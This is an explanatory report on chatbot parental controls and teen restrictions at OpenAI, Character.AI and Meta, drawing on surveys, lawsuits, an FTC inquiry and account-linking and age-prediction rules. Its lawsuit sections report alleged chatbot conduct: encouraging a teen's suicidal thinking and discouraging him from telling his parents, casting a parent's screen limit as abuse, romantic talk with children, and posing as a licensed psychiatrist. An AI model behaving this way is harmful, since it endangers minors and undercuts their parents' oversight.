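# Parental Controls on Teenagers' Chatbot Use Introduced in 2025, and What They Let Parents Decide

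## The chatbots, their teenage users and three things a parent might control

Parental controls on chatbots are settings that let a parent change how an AI system works on a teenager's account. In 2025 three American companies introduced or announced them: OpenAI for ChatGPT, Character.AI for its platform of invented personas, and Meta for the chatbots inside its social networks. The companies were under pressure from lawsuits, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency) and new law in California. Between 2025 and late 2026 all three also set limits for under-18s that apply regardless of what a parent wants, so it is unclear how much the controls let a parent decide. A parent may be able to block the app from ten in the evening, for example, but have little say in how it answers a question about sex or religion.

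### ChatGPT, Character.AI and Meta's chatbots

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in 2022, is a general assistant that answers typed or spoken requests on almost any subject. A teenager can use it for help with an algebra problem, a recipe or a falling-out with a friend. A parent who shuts off ChatGPT to stop the advice about the friend also removes the help with algebra.

Character.AI is the best-known companion chatbot, meaning a chatbot that sustains a human-like social relationship with its user. The user picks a persona, such as an anime character, a dead president or a made-up boyfriend, and other users have written most of these. The program plays the part throughout the conversation. This free back-and-forth, or open-ended chat, was for years the main thing the platform offered. In its survey report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit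 that reviews media for families, named Character.AI and Replika when it explained to teenagers what an AI companion is.

Meta offers both kinds of product. Its assistant, Meta AI, answers questions much as ChatGPT does, inside Instagram, Messenger, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta also has AI characters, and *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes these as chatbots "with different personalities that users create with Meta's tools". Meta has set different rules for teenagers' use of the two. When Meta announced its parental controls, Fortune (2025) reported that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with the characters but not the assistant.

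### How many teenagers use them

The most reliable figures come from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. It covers 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, surveyed online between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The polling firm Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. The survey found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. Use rose with age, from 57% at 13 and 14 to 68% at 15 to 17. OpenAI introduced its parental controls during the survey period, so the figures give a rough picture of chatbot use when the controls arrived but can't be used to measure their effect.

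Of the three companies' chatbots, ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers, Meta AI 20% and Character.AI 9%. Google's Gemini reached 23%. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year used Character.AI, against 7% in higher-earning households. Meta's 20% may understate how easily teenagers can reach its chatbots, which are built into apps many of them already use. About six in ten teenagers were on Instagram, 31% on Facebook and 24% on WhatsApp.

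Teenagers mostly use chatbots for ordinary things. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 57% of teenagers had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had held casual conversations with one, and 12% had sought emotional support or advice.

The reported figure for companions is far higher. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the survey report mentioned above, stated that companion use had become mainstream and that half of teenagers were regular users. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) puts the share who had ever used one at 72%. Pew's figure for Character.AI is only 9%, and the definition of a companion explains much of the difference. The survey described companions as "digital friends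 or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Respondents were told that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used that way, but that homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions did not.

Michael Robb, one of the study's authors, told Education Week (2025) that some of the 1,060 teenagers the researchers surveyed in April and May 2025 might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. He still thought it likely that many of them used companions. The 72% is probably best taken as a generous estimate of how many teenagers have ever treated any chatbot as company. It does not measure how many use a companion app.

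Emotional use is hard to measure because estimates depend on the question asked. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used any kind of AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, including non-users, and its phrase "emotional support or advice" sounds more serious than talking over a problem. Emotional use may also have grown between the two surveys.

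It is also unclear whether overall use is still rising. The most recent figures, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), come from a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children, published in October 2026. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI chatbots in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. The 77% looks like a rise on Pew's 64%, but the pollsters and the wording differ. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an international non-profit whose members include Google and TikTok, put the same questions to American children in autumn 2025 and spring 2026 and found use of generative AI flat, at 74% and then 72%.

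The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the October survey also found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including more than a third of the 9-year-olds. Teen settings were never designed for children this young.

### How much parents know

Pew also questioned a parent of each teenager, and *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers. While 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, 51% of parents said their teenager did, 18% said no, and about three in ten were not sure. At least 13% of parents therefore did not know that their teenager used chatbots, or about one in five parents of teenage users. The true share is higher if any parents wrongly answered yes.

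FOSI's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids’ Digital Lives* (2026) found a gap of similar size with a weaker method. In that survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. Ipsos surveyed about 4,000 parents and children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in spring 2026. FOSI did not weight the answers to match the population. TikTok and a Disney grant programme supported the work.

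FOSI's later *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports that 51% of teenagers used chatbots daily and that 51% of parents thought their teenagers did. These matching figures do not necessarily contradict the findings above, because FOSI surveyed only teenagers who used chatbots and parents of such teenagers. Parents who didn't know their teenager used chatbots were very unlikely to be in the sample. The totals could also match if many parents guessed wrong in opposite directions.

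The same selection probably explains why 90% of the parents in that survey said they had talked to their teenager about chatbot safety in the past year. Pew found that roughly four in ten parents never talked with their teenager about chatbots, and in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey 43% of 13- to 17-year-olds said no parent had talked with them about how to use AI safely.

A parent who knows that a teenager uses a chatbot may still not know what is in the conversations. In that March survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something from one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult. But teenagers may not be hiding much on purpose, since 84% of those in FOSI's later survey said they would be okay with a parent checking their chatbot history.

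Parents are more comfortable with some uses of chatbots than others. About eight in ten told Pew they would accept their teenager searching for information with one, and roughly six in ten would accept help with schoolwork. Fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation, and only 18% with emotional support or advice. Acceptance of emotional support was higher in lower-income households, at three in ten parents, and Black parents were more open to it than White or Hispanic parents. Any single rule a company sets on emotional support will therefore go against some families' wishes.

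### Who decides, and over what

Companies often announce parental controls and teen restrictions in the same post, and both are called protection for teenagers. A parental control is a setting on a teenager's account that a parent, not the teenager or the company, can change. A teen restriction is a limit that the company applies to users it treats as under 18, whatever their parents want.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes both a teen restriction and a parental control. The restriction is that OpenAI automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The control is Quiet Hours, which parents can set if they have linked the teenager's account to their own.

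Meta promised parents a switch for AI characters in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Three months later, before releasing the switch, it announced that it was closing the existing characters to teenagers everywhere. That suited parents who wanted the characters gone, but it took the promised choice away from parents who would have allowed some or all of them.

Parents can also have more or less control over what the chatbot does. Control over access means deciding whether and when a teenager can use the chatbot, and with which functions. A mother has this control if she can make ChatGPT unavailable from ten at night to keep her son from using it in bed. This is like taking his phone away at bedtime, and she doesn't need an opinion about what the chatbot writes to do it.

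Control over content means deciding which subjects or kinds of material the chatbot refuses or softens. For example, if a fifteen-year-old who writes horror stories asks for a murder scene, the chatbot might write it in full, tone down the gore or decline. A parent with control over content could make these preset limits stricter or looser.

Control over values means deciding what moral, religious or political outlook the chatbot conveys and what kind of advice it gives. For example, a sixteen-year-old might tell the chatbot that she no longer believes and does not want to go to church with her family on Sunday. The chatbot could treat this as her own decision and help her put it into words, or it could ask her to keep going for now and talk to her parents or her priest. A filter would catch neither reply, but a devout family would object to the first and a secular family to the second. A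 parent with control over values could choose which one the chatbot gives.

These three kinds of control overlap. If a content rule stops a chatbot from discussing contraception, a teenager may well take the refusal as a judgement on the subject. Control over access is also a crude substitute for the other two, since a chatbot that is switched off conveys no outlook. But switching it off does not let a parent change its answers, as control over values would.

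In FOSI's later survey, 86% of parents said they would find content filters helpful, and 77% said the same of time limits. None of the tools in the survey's published summary would let a parent set the chatbot's outlook, so the figures don't show how many parents would want that.

Some features give parents information rather than control. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) introduced a feature that shows supervising parents which topics a teenager has raised with the company's assistant. A parent can respond by talking to the teenager or changing a setting, but the information itself does not change how the chatbot answers. This report therefore judges each feature by how much control over access, content or values it gives the parent, and how much the company keeps.

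The main changes fall between March 2025 and August 2026. In the entry for 18 December 2025, the Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, and the Under-18 Principles are the part of it that covers users aged 13 to 17.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Introduces Parental Insights |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduces parental controls for ChatGPT |
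| 17 October 2025 | Meta | Announces parental controls for AI characters |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI | Adds the Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announces a pause on teenagers' access to AI characters |
| April 2026 | Meta | Introduces topic insights for parents |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

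## The lawsuits and the federal inquiry that preceded the changes

Parents were suing chatbot companies before any of the three companies offered parental controls. Three suits drew most of the attention: one in Florida and one in Texas against Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and one in California against OpenAI. All three concern children who died by suicide or were harmed in other ways. The Character.AI families settled before trial and the California case was still open in 2026, so the accounts below of what the chatbots did are the families' allegations, not court findings.

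### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed the Florida suit in federal court in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died at age 14. She alleged that he had formed an intense and partly sexual attachment to a Character.AI persona based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had designed its product to create such attachments. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had a licensing deal with it. By Garcia's account, she had taken Sewell's phone away after trouble at school and he had found it again. She had some control over his access to the persona but little idea what messages it was sending him.

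Garcia asked for damages and for a court order requiring the company to filter harmful output, limit its use of minors' data and warn parents that the app was unsuitable for children. The order would have left parents better informed but given them no new settings to change.

Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. According to AEI, an American think tank, the company made two main arguments. It said courts had consistently thrown out negligence and product-liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, even where a minor had died by suicide. It also said users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, and that the order Garcia sought would violate this right by fundamentally changing how the chatbots work.

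Judge Anne Conway rejected most of this on 21 May 2025, but some accounts overstate what she decided. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) goes further than the ruling. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models are not speech, but the passage it quoted is narrower. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech. An Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center includes her qualification "at this stage". She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", which is hard to reconcile with a ruling that the output is not speech.

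A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, so Conway made no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported, and let most of the others go forward, including those against Google. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That probably worried other developers more than the speech question did, because a missing age check or parental tool looks like a design choice.

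FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the First Amendment analysis in Conway's ruling "cursory" in its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It also notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties later settled, so no appeal court decided whether Conway was right, and other judges are free to disagree with her.

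Whether chatbot output is protected speech mainly affects how companies and the state divide control over content, and parents gain no say over the answers either way. If the output is protected, legislators will struggle to dictate what a chatbot may tell a fifteen-year-old, and the developer's own rules will govern. Legislators have more room to set limits if it isn't protected.

### The Texas suit

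Two Texas families sued Character Technologies in December 2024. One family had limited the screen time of their 17-year-old son, who has autism. He complained about this to a Character.AI persona, and according to the suit it replied that it was not surprised to read of children who kill their parents after years of abuse. The other family alleged that their daughter started using the app at nine and encountered sexualised content there.

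The reply to the boy shows why control over access doesn't amount to control over values. His parents had set a limit, and the persona's reply treated it as abuse. But the families' lawyers picked the screenshots, and a handful of striking replies can't show how often Character.AI's personas responded this way.

The families asked the court to go beyond parental controls and take the platform offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects.

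### The settlements and the sale of Character.AI

More families from Colorado and New York sued in September 2025. Some also complained that Google's Family Link, a general parental-control app for children's devices and accounts, had falsely reassured them.

Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several of the families' suits, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the number at five. The legal blogger midwesterncitizen writes in *When Chatbots Talk* that the settlements reportedly covered the Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York cases. The parties did not announce terms, so it is not known whether any family obtained a promise about tools for parents. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s before it agreed to settle.

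Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots had "preyed on children". Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which is too broad to show how much the lawsuits contributed. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported, citing the company's court filings, that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

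On 2 December the company announced a buyer for the app, a new firm called Smirks and Pangs. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration and named Disney as the buyer of a $20 million package that includes a technology licence. Smirks and Pangs will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA. State attorneys general had opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general wanted seven more days before the hearing. Excluding existing accounts does not determine whether a new owner would admit teenagers again or what it would offer their parents.

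### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they believe that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They also alleged that OpenAI's automated moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations and nobody alerted the family. If that is right, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger, but the company had no way to alert his parents.

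The Raines asked explicitly for parental controls. The Los Angeles Times (2025) lists age verification, parental consent and control for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. The family also wanted OpenAI to:

- notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- build in refusals that no user can get around
- warn users about psychological dependency
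- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

They wanted it to delete models built on minors' conversations as well, as Tech Policy Press noted.

The best-known suit by parents asked for more parental control over access and stricter company control over content. The consent requirement and parental controls would shift authority to parents, and the alerts would give them information to act on. The refusals and automatic endings would instead restrict at least teenage users.

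California law requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives mental-health counselling, with limited exceptions. The Raines argued in their lawsuit that ChatGPT had in effect provided counselling while bypassing that protection. A court that accepted this argument would require a parent's involvement before a chatbot could counsel a teenager, which is a much stronger protection than optional parental controls.

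The family's lawyers also used OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The multi-turn test also used harder material, so length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI conceded in a post on the day the family sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

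OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of the product. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. Whatever its legal force, that rule was a weak safeguard. ChatGPT had no linked accounts when Adam was using it, so his parents had no setting for giving or refusing permission.

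By then the Raines had amended their claim to allege intentional misconduct, arguing that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died. The case was ongoing in March 2026.

### Later suits over what OpenAI told parents

Other families later sued too, and not all of the cases involve teenagers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers an April 2026 ruling that let a federal suit over a man's death continue alongside a state suit over his mother's. California courts have coordinated many of the private claims in a single proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join that proceeding.

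The Raines complained that ChatGPT had no parental controls, but state attorneys general have made different arguments. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, eight months after OpenAI introduced the controls. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's parental-controls page. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and they emphasize the claims made to parents. The states also object that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and argue that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

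The eight suits should count as one legal theory, since the states share counsel and large passages are identical. Even so, a company that advertises parental controls now risks a deception claim if they don't work as described. That gives it a reason to make them work, and perhaps also to promise parents less.

### Reuters' report on Meta's internal rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the examples allowing such conversations were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

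The report is unusually direct evidence that Meta controlled what its chatbots could say. The families who sued had to infer a company's choices from what a chatbot wrote, but Meta's staff had written theirs down in a document, with examples. Parents had no part in making those choices and no way to learn of them. The document set the outer limit of what was acceptable and did not record conversations, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots talked to minors like this.

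Two weeks later Meta announced interim changes. It would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and not to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It would also limit which AI characters teenagers could reach. These changes gave parents no new settings, which came later.

### The Senate hearing

On 16 September 2025 three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and the mother of the boy in the Texas suit, who appeared as Jane Doe.

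Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". She also told the senators that, even after her son's death, she had not been able to see all of his last messages because Character.AI treated them as confidential.

Raine described how ChatGPT had gone from a homework helper to Adam's confidant. Such a shift is hard to prevent by controlling access, because parents who approve of a chatbot for schoolwork may not notice when their child starts confiding in it.

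Jane Doe told the subcommittee that her family had limited their son's screen time and kept him off social media. She also said Character.AI had pushed her claim into private arbitration, relying on terms her son had accepted at 15 that capped its liability at $100. The company denied asserting such a cap.

The parents testified under oath, but they were suing the companies, and no company executive testified alongside them to dispute their accounts. Their testimony is better evidence of what they had been unable to see or do than of what caused the harm.

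### The FTC's orders

The FTC (2025) announced on 11 September 2025 that it was ordering seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel companies to supply information for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders therefore did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

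One commissioner, Mark Meador, mentioned Adam Raine when explaining his vote. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said that familiar internet platforms carry known risks and "offer parental controls to families", whereas chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm are "a threat of a wholly new order".

The questions themselves are in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), which gave each company 45 days to answer under oath. The FTC defined an AI companion broadly enough to cover a general assistant that offers educational advice or emotional support, so ChatGPT fell within it. Several questions concern parents and minors:

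- **Parental controls:** what research the company had done on them, whether each setting was on by default, and how many users in each age group had opted in.
- **Age limits:** how the company checks or estimates age, including techniques that it considered and rejected.
- **Sexual content:** how the company decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, and how common they were.
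- **Complaints:** what users had reported about parental controls and about harm to minors, and what concerns employees had raised.
- **Claims to the public:** what the company had told people about use by minors and about its parental controls.

The FTC asked for counts that would show how many families switch on parental controls. Full answers would fill a large gap, because a control that few families use gives parents little authority in practice. But the public may never see each company's counts, since the agency promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. Because the FTC treated parental controls as a way to reduce harm, it did not ask about control over values.

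The agency generally publishes a report once it has analysed the answers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). No report from this study appears to have come out by late 2026. That isn't unusual, as the FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and didn't report on them until September 2024.

A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public in autumn 2026. It covers consumer and safety risks from their products, and the agency was preparing to demand documents and executives' testimony, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). The 2025 orders belong to a study of companion chatbots and minors, not to an investigation of particular companies.

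### Whether these events prompted the controls

The companies often acted soon after a lawsuit or a damaging report.

| Event | Company's next step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024: Garcia sues | Character.AI announces safety changes for under-18s | Same day |
| 9 December 2024: Texas families sue | Character.AI promises parental controls | 3 days |
| 14 August 2025: Reuters reports on Meta's rules | Meta announces interim limits for teenagers | About 2 weeks |
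| 26 August 2025: the Raines sue | OpenAI says that it plans parental controls | 1 day at most |
| 10 September 2025: the FTC issues its orders | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | 7 weeks |

A short gap between a lawsuit and an announcement does not prove that one caused the other, because a company may announce early what it was already building. When Character.AI made its promise in December 2024, it also announced a separate model for teenagers, which it can hardly have developed in the three days after the Texas suit. The Garcia suit, filed seven weeks earlier, is a more likely cause, although some of the work may have begun before that too. The FTC's orders did not cause Parental Insights, which Character.AI had introduced six months before them.

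Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), published the day after the Raines sued, mentions an OpenAI blog post that promised parental controls. On 2 September, OpenAI said the controls would arrive within a month. Both statements came before the FTC's orders, so the orders did not prompt the promise.

It is less certain whether the Raine suit prompted the controls. OpenAI said in its first post that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak now, which comes close to admitting that such cases set the timing. A week later it added that the work had already been under way. That is plausible, because it released the controls only 34 days after the suit and would otherwise have had to design and test account linking in that time. The suit probably hurried a project that OpenAI had at least considered, but no public evidence shows when the project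 started.

Character.AI's decision to close open-ended chat to teenagers is the best-documented case of outside pressure changing a product, though it restricted teenagers' use rather than giving parents a control. The company said in October 2025 that it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers. It did not single out the FTC, but its answers to the FTC had been due only days earlier. The day before the announcement, two senators had also introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

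Meta confirmed that it removed its rules on romantic talk after questions from Reuters reporters, so that change can be traced directly to Reuters. The reporting may also have prompted the parental controls Meta announced on 17 October, but this is an inference. By then, Meta had also received the FTC's orders, and California's governor had signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October.

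Some evidence suggests that Meta would not have offered the controls unprompted. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a child-safety case, which Meta went on to lose. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta objected that the state had picked its documents selectively. If the message is accurate, Meta had considered and rejected an off switch for parents well before the Reuters report and the FTC's orders.

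## How a teenager's account comes under parental control

Parents can't change any setting on a teenager's ChatGPT account until the teenager has agreed to link it to theirs. OpenAI has had this rule since it introduced parental controls in September 2025, and kept it when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. OpenAI applies its own teen restrictions without anyone's agreement, so a fifteen-year-old may be subject to all of them even if the parents can't change any settings.

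### Linking and unlinking in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's help-centre page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either a parent or a teenager can start linking their accounts. To invite a teenager, a parent opens the parental-controls page in ChatGPT's settings and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager gets a message with a link and must accept before the parent can manage anything. A teenager can also invite a parent, who then has to accept. Once they have linked their accounts, the teenager can see which settings the parent manages but can't change them.

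A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. This matters most when parents live apart. If the mother's account is the linked one, the father can't set his own controls for the weekends his daughter spends with him, and any safety notification goes to the mother. The steps OpenAI lists for linking accounts don't include proof that the adult is the teenager's parent or guardian, so the company largely relies on families to link the right people.

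In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said it may take hours for accounts to link and for safety alerts to become active, for reasons of security and scale, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. A parent who sets up the controls during a crisis may therefore have to wait for them to work.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time without the other's approval. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications for that account. Quiet hours, when the parent has blocked ChatGPT, also stop applying. OpenAI's own teen restrictions should stay in place, because they depend on whether the company treats the user as under 18, not on the link.

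These rules have changed little since OpenAI launched the controls in 2025. At launch, teenagers had to accept a parent's invitation or send one themselves, and they could unlink their account, though the parent would be notified.

### What the teenager's consent does to the parent's authority

A teenager can't switch off a single setting that a parent has chosen, but can unlink the account, which ends all the parent's controls. A father who wants to block ChatGPT after 9 p.m. might therefore settle for 11 p.m. if he thinks his son would otherwise unlink, because he would lose the safety notifications too.

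In many families, parents own or pay for the teenager's phone, so they can make linking the accounts a condition of using it. They are notified if the teenager unlinks, which helps them enforce this condition, since they might otherwise not find out for months. But parents who can already set and enforce such conditions probably need the controls least. The controls are weakest in families where the parent and the teenager are in open conflict over the chatbot.

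It makes sense to require the teenager to accept the invitation, because otherwise a stranger or an ex-partner could take over the settings with just a phone number or email address. This doesn't explain why the teenager can also end the link without the parent's agreement. OpenAI could require both people to agree before a link ends, at least for younger teenagers, but a teenager linked to someone who mistreats them would then need that person's agreement to leave.

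Under the linking rules, a parent has no control unless the minor consents. Fortune (2026) wrote that both have to opt in. The Raines had instead wanted minors to need a parent's consent.

### Supervision at Meta and reports at Character.AI

Meta's parental controls for its chatbots are part of a supervision system that Instagram introduced in 2022, before Meta had AI characters. That system also required the parent and the teenager to agree. Either could send the invitation, and the other had to accept it. Either could also end supervision, and Instagram would then notify the other. Supervision stopped when the teenager turned 18.

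Meta has since given teenagers a reason to accept parental supervision. In September 2024 it began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, a version of Instagram with stricter default settings, and those under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen those settings. Teenagers have less to gain from linking their account to a parent's at OpenAI, although a linked parent may be able to switch off one of the filters for sensitive content.

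In October 2025, Meta described its controls for AI characters as new supervision tools in addition to its automatic protections. A teenager's account without parental supervision set up would therefore keep the automatic protections, but the parent could not turn the characters off.

Character.AI's Parental Insights gives a parent less than either of these. The teenager starts it by entering a parent's email address in the app's settings. The parent then receives a weekly email about the teenager's activity. The parent doesn't need an account and has no settings to manage, so Parental Insights is not a parental control in the sense used here. A parent who wants the reports has to persuade the teenager to turn them on.

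Character.AI's sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, so any parent's connection to such an account would presumably end too.

### What happens at 18

OpenAI ends the link when it concludes that the teenager has become an adult. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the user gets about a week's notice and then a reminder, and a linked parent is also notified. When the link ends, quiet hours stop, the parent no longer receives safety notifications, and OpenAI switches off the teen protections. Other settings stay as they were, so if a parent had turned off ChatGPT's memory, it would stay off until the user turned it back on. OpenAI was still introducing these automatic changes gradually in autumn 2026.

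The two can link their accounts again afterwards, but only if the new adult accepts. Adults can also choose one Trusted Contact, who need not be a parent. OpenAI may alert this person if it identifies a serious concern about suicide.

The rule seems fair for someone who has turned 18, but OpenAI can get a user's age wrong. It may rely on the age the user gave, a verified age or its own estimate. If it wrongly concludes that a sixteen-year-old is an adult, both the parent's controls and the teenager's protections end. A parent who spots the mistake during the week's notice can't correct it, because only the teenager can complete the age check. OpenAI advises such parents to talk with the teenager about verifying, but the teenager may well prefer the adult version and refuse. Even if the check later confirms that the user is under 18, the parent may have to link the accounts again, with the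 teenager's agreement.

Parents have less say over this rule than over any other rule on linking. They know their child's date of birth, but OpenAI gives them no way to provide it.

### How age prediction works

Age prediction software uses signals from an account to estimate whether its user is under 18. OpenAI described its plans for the software in September 2025, shortly before it released the parental controls. In December it said the rollout was in its early stages. On 20 January 2026, it announced the wider rollout on its consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The rollout in the European Union was to follow some weeks later.

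The January post lists four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals proves an age. Many teenagers ask for help with algebra in the late afternoon, but so do tutors and parents helping with homework. Because the software has to combine weak clues, including the stated age, a user who gave an adult's date of birth may still end up in the teen version.

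If a new age estimate suggests that an adult account belongs to someone under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. The user can still use the account but loses some functions and kinds of content. OpenAI also shows no advertisements to users it predicts are under 18.

OpenAI says it chooses the teen version when it lacks enough information or confidence about a user's age. This default mostly inconveniences adults, because an adult wrongly classified as a teenager has to prove their age, while a teenager is already in the version the company wants teenagers to use. The January post does not give the level of confidence the software needs, and the default's effect could vary greatly depending on that level.

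An adult who wants to leave the teen version goes through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both. It deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account.

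In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a quick way to confirm their age. According to its later help page, however, the option is not always available, except to adults whom a new age prediction has moved out of the adult version, who can verify their age at any time.

### Age checks at Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI needed a way to identify its under-18 users before it closed open-ended chat to them in November 2025. It built its own age-assurance model and said it would combine it with outside tools, including Persona. "Age assurance" is broader than age prediction and covers document and selfie checks as well as estimates from behaviour. An error had larger consequences on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, because it could cut an adult off from open-ended chat, the company's main offering, or leave a teenager with full access to it.

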